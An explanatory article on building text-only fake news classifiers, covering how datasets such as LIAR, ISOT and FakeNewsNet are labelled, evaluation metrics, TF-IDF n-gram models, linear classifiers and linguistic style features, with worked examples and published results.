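# Fake news detection with n-grams and linguistic features: how far simple text classifiers get

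## What a text-only fake news classifier is asked to predict

Fake news detection is a classification task in which a program takes a news item and returns a label, usually "fake" or "real". Some systems also use the publisher's name, the accounts that share a story, or the way it spreads through a network. A text-only classifier uses only the headline and the body. It turns them into numbers, such as a readability score or how often each word or short sequence of words occurs (a sequence of n consecutive words is called an n-gram), and learns from labelled examples which numbers go with which label. People build such classifiers because fact-checking by hand is slow and needs trained staff, and because the text is available as soon as an article goes online, before anybody has shared or investigated it.

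Murayama (2021), in *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification*, surveyed 118 datasets and found two definitions of fake news in use. The broad definition includes all false news, while the narrow one, which most papers adopt, also requires that the author meant to deceive. Murayama doubts that these papers follow their own definition, since their labels mostly come from fact-checking sites, which rarely rule on intent. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, avoid the word "fake" for much the same reason and write "unreliable news" instead. In practice, a classifier learns to predict whatever the builders of its dataset labeled as fake, and builders have chosen those labels in quite different ways.

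### Evidence outside the text

In a speech announcing his run for president, Donald Trump said that US gross domestic product is "never below zero". The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the statement "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating, because official figures showed growth below zero 42 times in 68 years. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) prints the case as a sample from a dataset of such verdicts. The wording alone doesn't show whether the statement is true. If growth had never been below zero, the same sentence would have been true, but a program given only the sentence must give the same answer either way.

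*Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) compares two short articles about a Nintendo games console. The price is $299 in the real article and $99 in the invented one. A reader who does not know the console's price cannot tell from the number which article is real. But the invented article also has a misplaced apostrophe ("it's new Nintendo switch") and ends with a call to rush out and buy one, and a classifier could pick up on either. These features reflect who wrote the text and how carefully. They may accompany falsehood often enough to be useful, and every text-only classifier relies on that assumption.

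Detecting fake news from its text alone has some theoretical basis. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) sorts detection methods by whether they rely on knowledge, social context or style, and traces part of the style approach to the Undeutsch hypothesis in forensic psychology. The hypothesis holds that memories of events a person experienced differ in content and quality from imagined ones, so testimony about them should differ too. It is an awkward fit for news because reporters mostly write about things that happened to other people, and someone who sincerely repeats a false story isn't lying, so there is no deception for the text to reveal.

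Murayama distinguishes text-only detection from fact verification, where the program receives a claim together with evidence, such as a Wikipedia article, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Short claims often can't be assessed without evidence. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which has no truth value until one knows which senator is meant. Each of their annotators judged at least half of the claims sampled from 29 datasets impossible to assess without a search.

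### Checked claims, checked articles and rated publishers

The datasets differ most in what exactly somebody checked: a single claim, a whole article, or only the outlet that published it.

Wang's LIAR dataset is the standard collection of fact-checked claims. It holds 12,836 short statements, averaging about 18 words, from speeches, debates, advertisements and social media posts, most of them made between 2007 and 2016. PolitiFact's editors rated each one on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true", with a written justification. The true and false statements come from the same kinds of speaker and were rated by the same fact-checkers. Many later papers merge the six labels into two, but they don't all do it the same way, so two accuracies reported on LIAR may be for different tasks. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts the lower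 three labels as fake and the upper three as true, which gives 44% fake and 56% true. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (Iceland, 2023) drops the two middle labels, which presumably makes the task easier.

Twitter15 and Twitter16 are small datasets of 1,490 and 818 claims, each in the form of a tweet. The verdicts on which rumours were true and which were false come from Snopes, a fact-checking site.

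Checking a whole article takes more work, because some of its claims may be true and others false. For the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, which Potthast and colleagues compiled, five BuzzFeed journalists checked, claim by claim, everything that nine political publishers posted on Facebook on seven weekdays in September 2016. Three of the publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left, and three were hyperpartisan on the right. The journalists soon stopped sorting items into just fake and real, since hardly any fake story was false throughout, and instead rated them "mostly true", "mixture of true and false", "mostly false" or "no factual content". The corpus keeps the 1,627 articles that were still retrievable. In their experiments, Potthast and colleagues count both mixtures and mostly false articles as fake, which gives 299 fake articles and 1,264 real ones.

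Pérez-Rosas and colleagues got article-level labels more cheaply by commissioning the fakes. For FakeNewsAMT, they collected 240 reports from mainstream, mostly American news sites, checked them by hand, and cut each to an excerpt of about five sentences. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a false version of each on the same topic and at the same length. The labels on the resulting 480 texts are very reliable, but the fakes were never published as news. Their other dataset, Celebrity, uses gossip that actually circulated. It pairs false stories about public figures with legitimate ones from online magazines and tabloids. The researchers checked the claims against GossipCop, a site that rated entertainment stories, and other sources. The 2017 paper describes 100 articles of each kind, but the version Murayama lists has 250 of each.

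Some datasets give every article the rating that an organisation gave its outlet, without anyone checking the articles themselves. NELA-GT collects a year of articles from news sites and takes its publisher-level labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets. This method scales better than any other. The 2018 edition of NELA-GT has 713,000 articles, and the 2020 edition has nearly 1.8 million. Fakeddit applies the same idea to about 1.06 million Reddit posts, giving each post the label of the forum it appeared in.

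Many of the highest published scores come from tests on ISOT, a dataset from the University of Victoria in Canada. It has 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Most of the articles are about politics. No publisher supplies both real and fake articles, so an article's publisher fully determines its label.

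FakeNewsNet mixes article-level and source-level labels, though descriptions of it often miss this; Zhou and colleagues, for instance, list its labels as article-level. The political part uses PolitiFact's verdicts and has 432 fake and 624 real articles (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018). The entertainment part has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles. Its fake articles are stories that the fact-checker GossipCop scored below 5 out of 10. GossipCop wrote mainly about bad stories, and almost 90% of its scores were below 5, so the dataset's builders took real news from the entertainment site E! Online and counted everything there as real. A "real" label in this part may therefore mean only that E! Online published the story.

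A publisher-level label can be wrong for an individual story. On 6 September 2018 the Daily Mail accurately reported that Roy Moore, a failed candidate for the US Senate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million over an appearance on Cohen's television programme. Zhou and colleagues found very similar coverage on the same date from highly rated outlets such as the BBC. But Media Bias/Fact Check rates the Daily Mail's factual reporting "Low", so NELA-GT labels the story unreliable, and a classifier that called it reliable would be marked wrong.

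BuzzFeed-Webis gives a rough idea of how often labelling articles by outlet gets them wrong, because journalists' verdicts on its articles can be compared with the publishers' reputations. The journalists rated 458 of the 801 articles from the six hyperpartisan outlets mostly true. Labelling by outlet would have wrongly marked those 458, more than half the total, as fake. These were big political pages a few weeks before an election, and outlets that invent stories wholesale would presumably have a smaller share of articles rated mostly true.

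### How papers score a classifier

To evaluate a classifier, researchers split the labelled items into a training set, from which the program learns its weights, and a test set, which they don't use until the end. Often they also set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. The LIAR dataset is already split into 10,269 training, 1,284 validation and 1,283 test statements. The test score estimates how well the classifier will do on articles nobody has labelled yet, but the estimate is good only if those articles resemble the test set.

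The usual measures all start from a confusion matrix, a table of predictions against true labels. The BuzzFeed-Webis counts supply one. Take a crude rule that ignores the text and calls an article fake if its publisher is hyperpartisan and real if its publisher is mainstream. Leaving out the 64 articles without factual content, it does this:

| | Journalists' verdict: fake | Journalists' verdict: real |
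|---|---|---|
| **Rule's answer: fake** | 291 (true positives) | 458 (false positives) |
| **Rule's answer: real** | 8 (false negatives) | 806 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, here (291 + 806) / 1,563, or 70%. The majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, is 1,264 / 1,563, or 81%, so the rule is less accurate than a program that labels everything real. An accuracy figure means little without its baseline, which on LIAR's test set is 20.8% with six labels and about 56% when the labels are merged into two.

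Precision is the share of items flagged as fake that really are fake: 291 / (291 + 458), or 39%. Recall is the share of fake items that the rule flags: 291 / (291 + 8), or 97%. The two errors cost different people different things, since a false positive suppresses a legitimate article and a false negative lets a fake one through. (Precision also depends on how common fakes are in the set, which recall does not.)

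F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). It stays close to the lower of the two, so the rule's F1 is 56%, whereas the ordinary average would be 68%. The program that calls everything real has an F1 of zero despite its 81% accuracy, because its recall is zero. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. The same table gives an F1 of 78% for the real articles.

All of these measures require a yes-or-no prediction for each article. Most classifiers produce a score for each article and call it fake when the score passes a threshold. ROC-AUC and average precision evaluate the ranking by score, so they don't require a threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen real one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each fake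 article, counting down from the top of the ranking. For example, if five articles are ranked fake, real, real, fake, real, the precision is 1 at the first fake and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. Four of the six possible pairs of a fake and a real article are in the right order, so ROC-AUC is 0.67. If ten more real articles are added at the bottom, ROC-AUC rises to 0.92 because all 20 new pairs are in the right order, while average precision stays at 0.75. This is why Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, prefers average precision where fakes are rare.

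### Transformers and fine-tuning

Since the late 2010s, transformers have been a serious rival to word counts. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts that list according to the words around it, through a mechanism called self-attention. "Shot" can thus get different representations in a crime report and an article about vaccines, whereas a plain word count treats the two alike. The base version of BERT, the best-known early transformer, uses 768 numbers per word or word fragment and adjusts them in 12 layers. BERT is first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, chiefly by predicting hidden words from their context. To fine-tune it, a researcher adds a small classifying layer on top and trains the whole network a little further on labelled examples, here news items marked fake or real. This can take little computing power. Verma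 fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million adjustable weights, on a laptop's graphics card in two passes over the training data. Standard BERT accepts at most 512 word fragments, and Verma's main runs stopped at 256, so the network may receive only the opening of a long article.

### Artefacts and shortcut learning

A dataset artefact is a pattern that predicts the label only because of how somebody collected the data. If all the real articles in a set came from one newsroom, that newsroom's spelling conventions would predict "real" within the set but would not help identify true articles elsewhere. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on such patterns, so it scores well on the benchmark but fails on data from elsewhere. Researchers met the problem earlier in natural language inference, where a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.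 Answering requires both sentences, but models that received only the second still did much better than chance, because the people who wrote the sentences had used words that hinted at the intended answer.

Verma describes each document in a fake news dataset as having some content that bears on whether it is true and a provenance signature, meaning its publisher's habits of style, formatting and editing. When the fake and real classes come from different publishers, the signature carries far more information about the label within the dataset than it would among articles at large. Training rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them, so the model will use the signature if that is easier to learn. Verma argues that neither more articles of the same kind nor a larger network will correct this. On a test set drawn from the same publishers, a model that had only learned to recognise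 Reuters articles could score as well as one that had learned to recognise falsehood.

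## Building an n-gram classifier

An n-gram classifier works from a large table of numbers. Each row is an article, each column is a word or a short sequence of words, and each cell reflects how often that sequence occurs in that article. Training gives each column a weight. To label a new article, the program multiplies each of the article's numbers by its column's weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A model that does this is called a linear classifier. Training takes seconds at most. Deciding beforehand which columns to include and what to put in the cells takes more thought.

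### From raw text to tokens

The first step is to clean the text so that trivially different forms of a word, such as "Senate" and "senate", count as the same. Verma's program for ISOT joins each headline to its article, converts everything to lower case, deletes web and email addresses, and replaces every character other than a letter or an apostrophe with a space. It also discards documents shorter than 20 characters. It then splits the text at the spaces into tokens, which here are words.

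Cleaning also discards information, including exclamation marks and capitalization. In the two Nintendo articles, it would delete both prices, so the classifier couldn't detect the difference between them.

Many builders also delete stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Ahmed, Traoré and Saad (2017) did this in *Detection of Online Fake News Using N-Gram Analysis and Machine Learning Techniques*, then stemmed the remaining words, cutting them back to a common form so that "election" and "elections" share a column. They used the Porter stemmer, which strips suffixes by rule, so it turns "running" into "run" but does not change "ran".

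Stemming and removing stop words seem to matter little for articles of several hundred words. Verma skipped stemming, expecting little from it, and found that keeping the stop words raised F1 on ISOT only from 98.1% to 98.3%. A stop list is still worth reading before use. The English list Verma used, from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, contains "not", and removing that word makes "not guilty" look the same as "guilty".

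### Words, word pairs and character sequences

A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams. The sentence "the senate did not pass the budget" therefore has seven unigrams, six bigrams ("the senate", "senate did", "did not" and so on) and five trigrams.

A classifier that uses only unigrams ignores word order, so "Clinton attacks Trump" and "Trump attacks Clinton" produce identical rows. Bigrams separate the two, because only the first contains "clinton attacks". They also give fixed phrases such as "white house" their own column. When the program removes stop words before forming bigrams, as is usual, some bigrams join words that were not adjacent in the text. For example, "secretary of state" becomes "secretary state".

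Longer sequences carry more context, but each one occurs in fewer articles. In the 27,177 articles of Verma's ISOT training set, 30,473 different words, excluding stop words, occur in at least five articles. Those words could form about 930 million ordered pairs, but only about 145,000 bigrams occur in at least five articles. Trigrams and four-grams recur even less often, and a four-gram that occurs in only one training article doesn't help classify other articles. Most four-grams in a new article will usually be absent from the training set.

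The same procedure works on characters. The misspelling "goverment" has seven three-character sequences, and five of them ("gov", "ove", "ver", "men" and "ent") also occur in "government", so a character-based classifier still gets most of the evidence from the misspelt word. A word-based classifier gives the misspelling its own column, or drops it if it is rare. Character n-grams also suit languages that do not put spaces between words, but their weights are harder to interpret, since a large weight on "ent" could come from hundreds of words. Ahmed et al. and Verma both used word n-grams.

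### Pruning the vocabulary

A table with a column for every n-gram would be too large to use, so Verma drops terms that occur in fewer than five training articles or in more than 90% of them, then keeps at most the 50,000 most frequent. A term that occurs in only one article can do little except help the model memorise that article's label, and a term in nearly every article cannot separate the classes.

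The vocabulary limit hardly affected the result. On ISOT, a vocabulary of 5,000 unigrams and bigrams gave an F1 of 98.35%, 50,000 gave 98.14%, and the uncapped vocabulary of 175,406 gave 98.00%. These gaps are barely larger than the sampling error on a test set of 7,766 articles, so they only weakly suggest that the smaller vocabulary is better, but they are fairly good evidence that the larger one isn't needed.

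Even after pruning, almost every cell is zero. The average training article has non-zero values in 190 of the 50,000 columns. Programs therefore store only the non-zero cells, which reduces the size of this table from nearly 11 gigabytes to about 62 megabytes.

### Weighting terms with TF-IDF

If the cells hold raw counts, the largest numbers belong to words that are frequent in every article. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that is larger for rarer terms. The usual version, as given in scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer* documentation, is

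idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where N is the number of training documents and df(t) is the number that contain term t. The 1s inside the fraction act like one extra document containing every term once, and they prevent division by zero. The 1 at the end keeps a term that occurs in every document from getting a weight of zero.

Other versions of the formula go by the same name. A term found in one of four documents has an idf of 1.92 with the 1s inside the fraction and 2.39 without them. To reproduce a published score, a reader needs to know which version the paper used and whether it used two common adjustments.

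One adjustment is sublinear term frequency, which replaces the count tf with 1 + ln(tf). A word that occurs ten times then counts 3.3 times as much as a word that occurs once, so a name repeated throughout an article has less influence on the result. The other is length normalisation, which divides each value in an article's row by the square root of the sum of the squared values. Without this, long articles would have larger values and so more extreme scores. Verma used both adjustments, and dropping the sublinear one lowered F1 on ISOT by 0.4 percentage points.

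Four invented headlines are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. The two labeled real are "Senate delays vote Tuesday" and "Senate passes budget Tuesday", and the two labeled fake are "Watch Senate budget meltdown" and "Watch: Senate vote rigged".

"Senate" is in all four headlines, so its idf is ln(5/5) + 1 = 1.00. "Tuesday", "watch", "vote" and "budget" are in two headlines each, which gives ln(5/3) + 1 = 1.51. "Delays", "passes", "meltdown" and "rigged" are in one each, which gives ln(5/2) + 1 = 1.92. No word occurs twice in a headline, so every term frequency is 1, and each row contains 1.00, 1.51, 1.51, 1.92 and five zeros. Dividing each value by 3.04, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 0.33 for "senate", 0.50 for each word found in two headlines, and 0.63 for each word found in one.

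### Keeping test articles out of the vectoriser

The vectoriser turns text into rows of numbers. Its vocabulary and idf values must be computed from the training set alone. If they are computed from all the articles before the split, the test articles influence the model. This is a form of leakage, meaning that training or testing uses information that would be missing in real use.

The scikit-learn guide *Common pitfalls* shows how much choosing features before splitting the data can inflate test accuracy. Its example uses 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers with random labels, so there is nothing to learn. Choosing the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows before splitting gives a test accuracy of 76%, while choosing them on the training data alone gives 50%, which is chance level.

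That selection step uses the labels, but idf does not, and people often assume that steps which ignore the labels are safe to run before the split. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) tested this assumption in cross-validation, where a researcher divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn after training on the others. For three such steps in regression problems (selecting columns by variance, merging rare categories and rescaling), the performance estimates could be badly off in either direction. With tens of thousands of articles, computing idf too early probably has a small effect. But splitting first takes no extra effort, and scikit-learn's pipeline tool automatically refits the vectoriser on the training part in every round.

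Words that occur only in test articles then have no column, so the program ignores them, as it would have to ignore a name that first appeared in the news after training.

### Three ways to learn the weights

Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine all compute a score of the form w·x + b, where x is an article's row of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. They label the article "fake" if the score is above zero and "real" if it is below. The three methods differ in how they choose w and b.

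**Naive Bayes** estimates how common each term is in each class:

P(t | y) = (N(y,t) + α) / (N(y) + αV)

N(y,t) is the sum of term t's values over all training articles in class y, N(y) is the same sum over all terms, and V is the number of columns. The constant α gives terms that never occurred in a class a nonzero probability. Without this smoothing, the estimates would maximize the probability of the training articles and their labels, assuming that terms occur independently within a class. A term's weight is ln P(t | fake) − ln P(t | real).

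For the four headlines, with α set to 1, the values of "watch" add up to 0.99 in the fake class and 0 in the real class. The denominators are equal and cancel, so its weight is ln(1.99 / 1) = 0.69. By the same reasoning, "Tuesday" gets −0.69. "Meltdown" and "rigged" get 0.49, "delays" and "passes" get −0.49, and "senate", "vote" and "budget" get zero because they are equally common in both classes. b is zero because there are as many fake headlines as real ones.

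In a new headline, "Watch: Senate passes budget, watch reactions", the word "reactions" has no column, and "watch" occurs twice, so its term frequency is 1 + ln 2 = 1.69.

| Term | Term frequency | idf | Value after normalisation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watch | 1.69 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| senate | 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| passes | 1 | 1.92 | 0.52 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
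| budget | 1 | 1.51 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.23, so the classifier labels the headline fake, whether or not the Senate passed the budget.

Naive Bayes needs only one pass of counting and can work with few examples. Its weakness is that it assumes features are independent within each class. In a vocabulary of unigrams and bigrams, one mention of Hillary Clinton counts as three separate pieces of evidence ("hillary", "clinton" and "hillary clinton"), which makes the model overconfident.

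**Logistic regression** turns the score into a probability that the article is fake, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and searches for the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ln(1 + e^−m)

The sum runs over the training articles. The margin m is the article's score, with its sign reversed if the article is real, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The first part of the formula, half the sum of the squared weights, penalises large weights, and a larger C makes that penalty matter less. The penalty is needed because, with 50,000 columns and fewer than 30,000 articles, some weights will often fit the training labels perfectly but do poorly on other articles. Logistic regression learns all the weights together, so it can split the weight for one mention between "hillary" and "hillary clinton" instead of counting the mention repeatedly. It also gives a probability, which is useful when a human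 will review the doubtful cases.

**The linear support vector machine** (linear SVM) keeps the same penalty but replaces the sum:

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − m)²

An article with a margin of at least 1 adds nothing to the SVM's sum, so only articles near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the weights. A correctly classified article with a margin of 2 still adds 0.13 to the sum in logistic regression but nothing in the SVM. A misclassified article with a margin of −2 adds 2.13 in logistic regression and 9 in the SVM. The SVM therefore concentrates on hard cases, which often helps when there are many sparse columns, but this version also reacts more strongly to wrongly labeled articles, which could matter with publisher-level labels. The SVM's score also isn't a probability.

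Verma trained all three classifiers on the same ISOT articles and got an F1 of 95.6% for naive Bayes, 98.1% for logistic regression and 99.0% for the linear SVM. Verma fixed every setting in advance, so part of the gap between logistic regression and the SVM may come from the strength of the regularization penalty.

### Reading the weights

Each weight in a linear classifier belongs to a readable term. Sorting the weights shows which terms count most towards "fake" and which towards "real". Multiplying each weight by its term's value in an article, as in the table above, shows which terms decided that article's classification.

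"Watch" and "Tuesday" in the invented headlines come from the list of the twenty single words with the largest weights in Verma's logistic regression for ISOT. In that model, "watch" counts towards fake and weekday names count towards real. Neither has much to do with whether a story is true, and checking the list for such words is a quick way to find artefacts.

A sorted list of weights can mislead in two ways. First, a rare word may have a large weight but affect very few articles, so it helps to check how often each term contributes to a score. Second, when several terms nearly always occur together, the model can split the weight among them, so each looks less important than the phrase they belong to. Removing one of these terms and retraining may change almost nothing, because its weight shifts to the others.

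### The experiment by Ahmed, Traoré and Saad

Ahmed and colleagues collected 12,600 real political articles from Reuters and 12,600 fake ones from a dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle. All the articles date from 2016 and are longer than 200 characters. The collection later grew into the ISOT dataset, whose artefacts are now well documented.

The reported accuracies come from 1,000 real and 1,000 fake articles about the 2016 US election, not all 25,200 articles, according to Ahmed's (2017) *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity*, the master's thesis behind the paper. An earlier attempt, on articles from several years and a wider range of political topics, reached 98%. When the researchers narrowed the topic and matched the dates, to the same month where they could, the best score fell to 92%. This suggests that topic and date had accounted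 for some of the earlier accuracy. But the thesis doesn't give the size of the first set, so a change in the amount of training data may also have contributed to the drop.

They compared two weightings on the 2,000 articles, TF-IDF and term frequency (the count divided by the length of the article). They tested n-grams of one, two, three and four words separately, and kept the top 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 50,000 terms each time. They ran six classifiers on every combination, which gave 192 accuracies. Three of the six are linear: logistic regression, a linear SVM, and a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. The fourth, listed only as SVM, was presumably a version that can draw curved boundaries. The other two are a decision tree, which classifies an article by a series of yes-or-no tests on individual terms,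 and k-nearest neighbours, which gives an article the most common label among the training articles closest to it.

With TF-IDF and 50,000 terms, the accuracies were:

| Classifier | Unigrams | Bigrams | Trigrams | Four-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 89% | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Decision tree | 89% | 84% | 85% | 74% |
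| k-nearest neighbours | 83% | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| SVM | 84% | 54% | 48% | 45% |

Every classifier did best with single words and worst with four-grams. The linear ones lost about 10 points between the two, and the plain SVM fell to chance.

Vocabulary size made little difference for unigrams. The linear SVM scored 89% with 1,000 terms and 92% with 50,000. With four-grams, its score rose from 71% to 81%, as expected if each four-gram occurs in very few articles. A list of 1,000 four-grams leaves many articles with hardly any non-zero values, and an article with none gets its label from b alone. The weighting also mattered more for four-grams than for unigrams. With 50,000 terms, replacing TF-IDF with plain term frequency lowered the linear SVM's score from 92% to 87% on unigrams and from 81% to 61% on four-grams.

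Ahmed and colleagues tested each n-gram length on its own, so these figures don't show that adding bigrams to unigrams does harm. Verma tested them together on ISOT, and F1 rose slightly, from 98.01% with unigrams to 98.14% with bigrams added and 98.20% with trigrams as well. The thesis also reports a test on 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake, in which bigrams alone gave the best result, 90%, against 87% for unigrams. But the 90% came from a vocabulary of 10,000 bigrams, and the same classifier scored 85% with both 5,000 and 50,000, so the higher score may be due to chance.

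The news figures have a similar problem. The thesis describes five-fold cross-validation, which tests every article once, so an accuracy of 92% on 2,000 articles would have a sampling error of about ±1.2 points. Yet nine of the plain SVM's 32 scores are exactly 47% or 53%. A classifier that gave every article the same label would get those scores on a single test set split 47 to 53, but would get 50% across all five folds of a balanced set. If the figures do come from a single fold of 400 articles, the error is closer to ±2.7 points, and the linear SVM's lead over the three classifiers that scored 89% could be chance. Picking the best of 192 results also raises the top score a little. The fall from unigrams to four-grams is much too large and consistent for either effect to explain.

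The text of the thesis gives the lowest score as 45%, for k-nearest neighbours, but the tables include a score of 37%, for the plain SVM on four-grams.

Ahmed also tested n-grams with a linear SVM on Horne and Adalı's dataset and reached 87% accuracy in telling fake news from real. Horne and Adalı had reached 71% on the same dataset with hand-designed measures of style and readability.

Later papers cite the main result differently. *Transforming Fake News* (Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) gives 92% as the initial benchmark on ISOT, which it describes as a set of 45,000 articles. Verma cites accuracies in the high nineties, perhaps referring to the abandoned 98%. The 92% was measured on the 2,000 election articles, which were chosen to be similar in topic and date. Comparing it directly with a 99% from the full corpus would credit the newer model with a gain that may come partly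 or wholly from the larger, easier dataset.

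## Adding measures of style, grammar and readability

Most columns in an n-gram table represent names and topics, which go out of date. A weight for "clinton" learned from 2016 election coverage is little help in classifying an article about a vaccine. Other properties, such as sentence length or the share of pronouns, can be measured in any article. Researchers call these hand-designed measures linguistic features. Psychologists used them to study lying well before computer scientists tried them on fake news.

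### Lies, paid reviews and satire

In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues asked people to tell the truth or to lie, for example about their views on abortion, and compared the true and false statements. They described each statement by 29 measures, mostly the share of words in a given category. Liars referred to themselves less often and used more negative emotion words. The usual explanation is that liars distance themselves from what they say, and that inventing a story leaves them less attention for complex sentences. Using the measures, they classified 67% of the statements correctly when the topic stayed the same, and 61% overall.

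For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to invent 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels and mixed them with 400 real ones from the travel site TripAdvisor. The best of three human judges got 62% right. A classifier using word categories, a measure of style, reached 77%, while one using only unigrams and bigrams reached 90%.

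In *Fake News or Truth?*, Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016) built a satire classifier that used topic, absurdity, grammar and punctuation. Potthast and colleagues give its F1 as 87% on 360 articles, half of them satirical.

These results are encouraging, but in the last two studies the texts differ in more than whether they are true. Paid workers wrote the false reviews, and hotel guests wrote the real ones. The satire comes from comedy sites such as The Onion, and the real articles come from newspapers. A classifier could score well in either study by recognising the kind of writer.

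### Turning style into numbers

Punctuation is the simplest family of features. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues measured eleven types, including commas, dashes and exclamation marks. Anyone building a classifier has to count these marks before cleaning the text, because the steps described above delete nearly all of them.

A second family comes from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with a dictionary for each of several dozen categories, such as positive emotion, certainty or second-person pronouns. Each category's value is the percentage of a text's words that appear in its dictionary. The invented Nintendo article ends "So rush out and get yours today while the promotional offer is running." One of these 13 words, "yours", is a second-person pronoun, so the sentence scores 7.7% in that category. The program ignores context, so "hard" and "cool", which *LingML* (Singh, Liu and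 colleagues, 2024) lists as words of feeling, presumably still count as such in "hard drive" and "cool weather".

Readability formulas estimate how difficult a text is. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the American school grade at which a pupil should be able to follow it:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence about rushing out has 13 words and 19 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × 19/13 − 15.59, or 6.7. The real Nintendo article ends "Motion sensors enable players to feel virtual water being poured into a virtual cup." That sentence has 14 words and 26 syllables, so its grade is 11.8. The sentences are almost equally long, so the difference of five grades comes from longer words such as "virtual" and "enable". Shuffling the words would leave both grades unchanged, because the formula doesn't depend on meaning or even grammar.

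Other readability formulas differ mainly in how they define a difficult word. Gunning Fog, for instance, counts words of three or more syllables, while the Automated Readability Index uses characters per word. The 26 readability features in Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' experiments also include plain counts of characters, syllables and paragraphs, so they partly measure text length.

Part-of-speech n-grams capture grammar rather than topic. A tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, turns "the senate did not pass the budget" into determiner, noun, verb, adverb, verb, determiner, noun. "The court did not hear the appeal" has a different topic but gives the same sequence, and therefore the same part-of-speech n-grams. Stop-word n-grams similarly leave out the topic by keeping only the stop words, which reduces both sentences to "the did not the". Stylometry, the statistical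 study of writing style, has long used such words to identify authors, because people use them often and rarely choose them deliberately.

Parsers go further and divide a sentence into nested phrases. They split the senate sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and split "the senate" and "the budget" each into a determiner and a noun. Each kind of split is a grammar rule, and the program counts how often each rule occurs. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues used rules that also include words, such as one for "commission" as a noun inside a noun phrase. Counting that rule is nearly the same as counting the word "commission", so their syntax features overlap heavily with unigrams.

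To combine these measures with TF-IDF values, a builder puts them on a similar scale and adds them as extra columns. Singh and colleagues scale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a word count of 700 would appear alongside TF-IDF values below 1. Even a tiny weight on the word count would then change the score a lot, so the penalty on large weights would barely limit its effect. The means and standard deviations should come from the training set alone, for the same reason as the idf values.

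### Two datasets of fakes, one invented and one collected

For FakeNewsAMT, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues tried to make the real and fake articles differ only in whether they were true. They asked the Mechanical Turk workers to imitate a journalist's style, keep the names from the original report and avoid unrealistic content. Each worker could submit only one article, so no single writer's habits could dominate. The fake articles average 132 words and the real excerpts 139.

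For the Celebrity dataset, many of the real articles that the researchers first found merely denied a rumour, so a pair of headlines might differ only in the word "not". They therefore looked for other coverage of the same person. For example, they paired a story about Jennifer Aniston fighting with her husband with one about the couple enjoying dinner. They did not match the articles by length, and in the 2017 version real articles average 709 words and fake ones 399.

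A linear SVM with five-fold cross-validation gave the following accuracies in the 2017 preprint. Both datasets are half fake, so guessing gives 50%.

| Features | FakeNewsAMT (480 articles) | Celebrity (200 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 71% | 70% |
| LIWC, summary measures | 61% | 65% |
| LIWC, grammatical categories | 67% | 64% |
| LIWC, psychological categories | 56% | 58% |
| LIWC, all categories and punctuation | 70% | 67% |
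| Readability | 78% | 50% |
| Unigrams and bigrams | 62% | 67% |
| Syntax | 65% | 67% |
| All features | 74% | 73% |

The psychological categories are closest to the theory of lying, but across both datasets only readability on Celebrity did worse. Eleven punctuation counts beat 40 psychological categories by at least 12 points.

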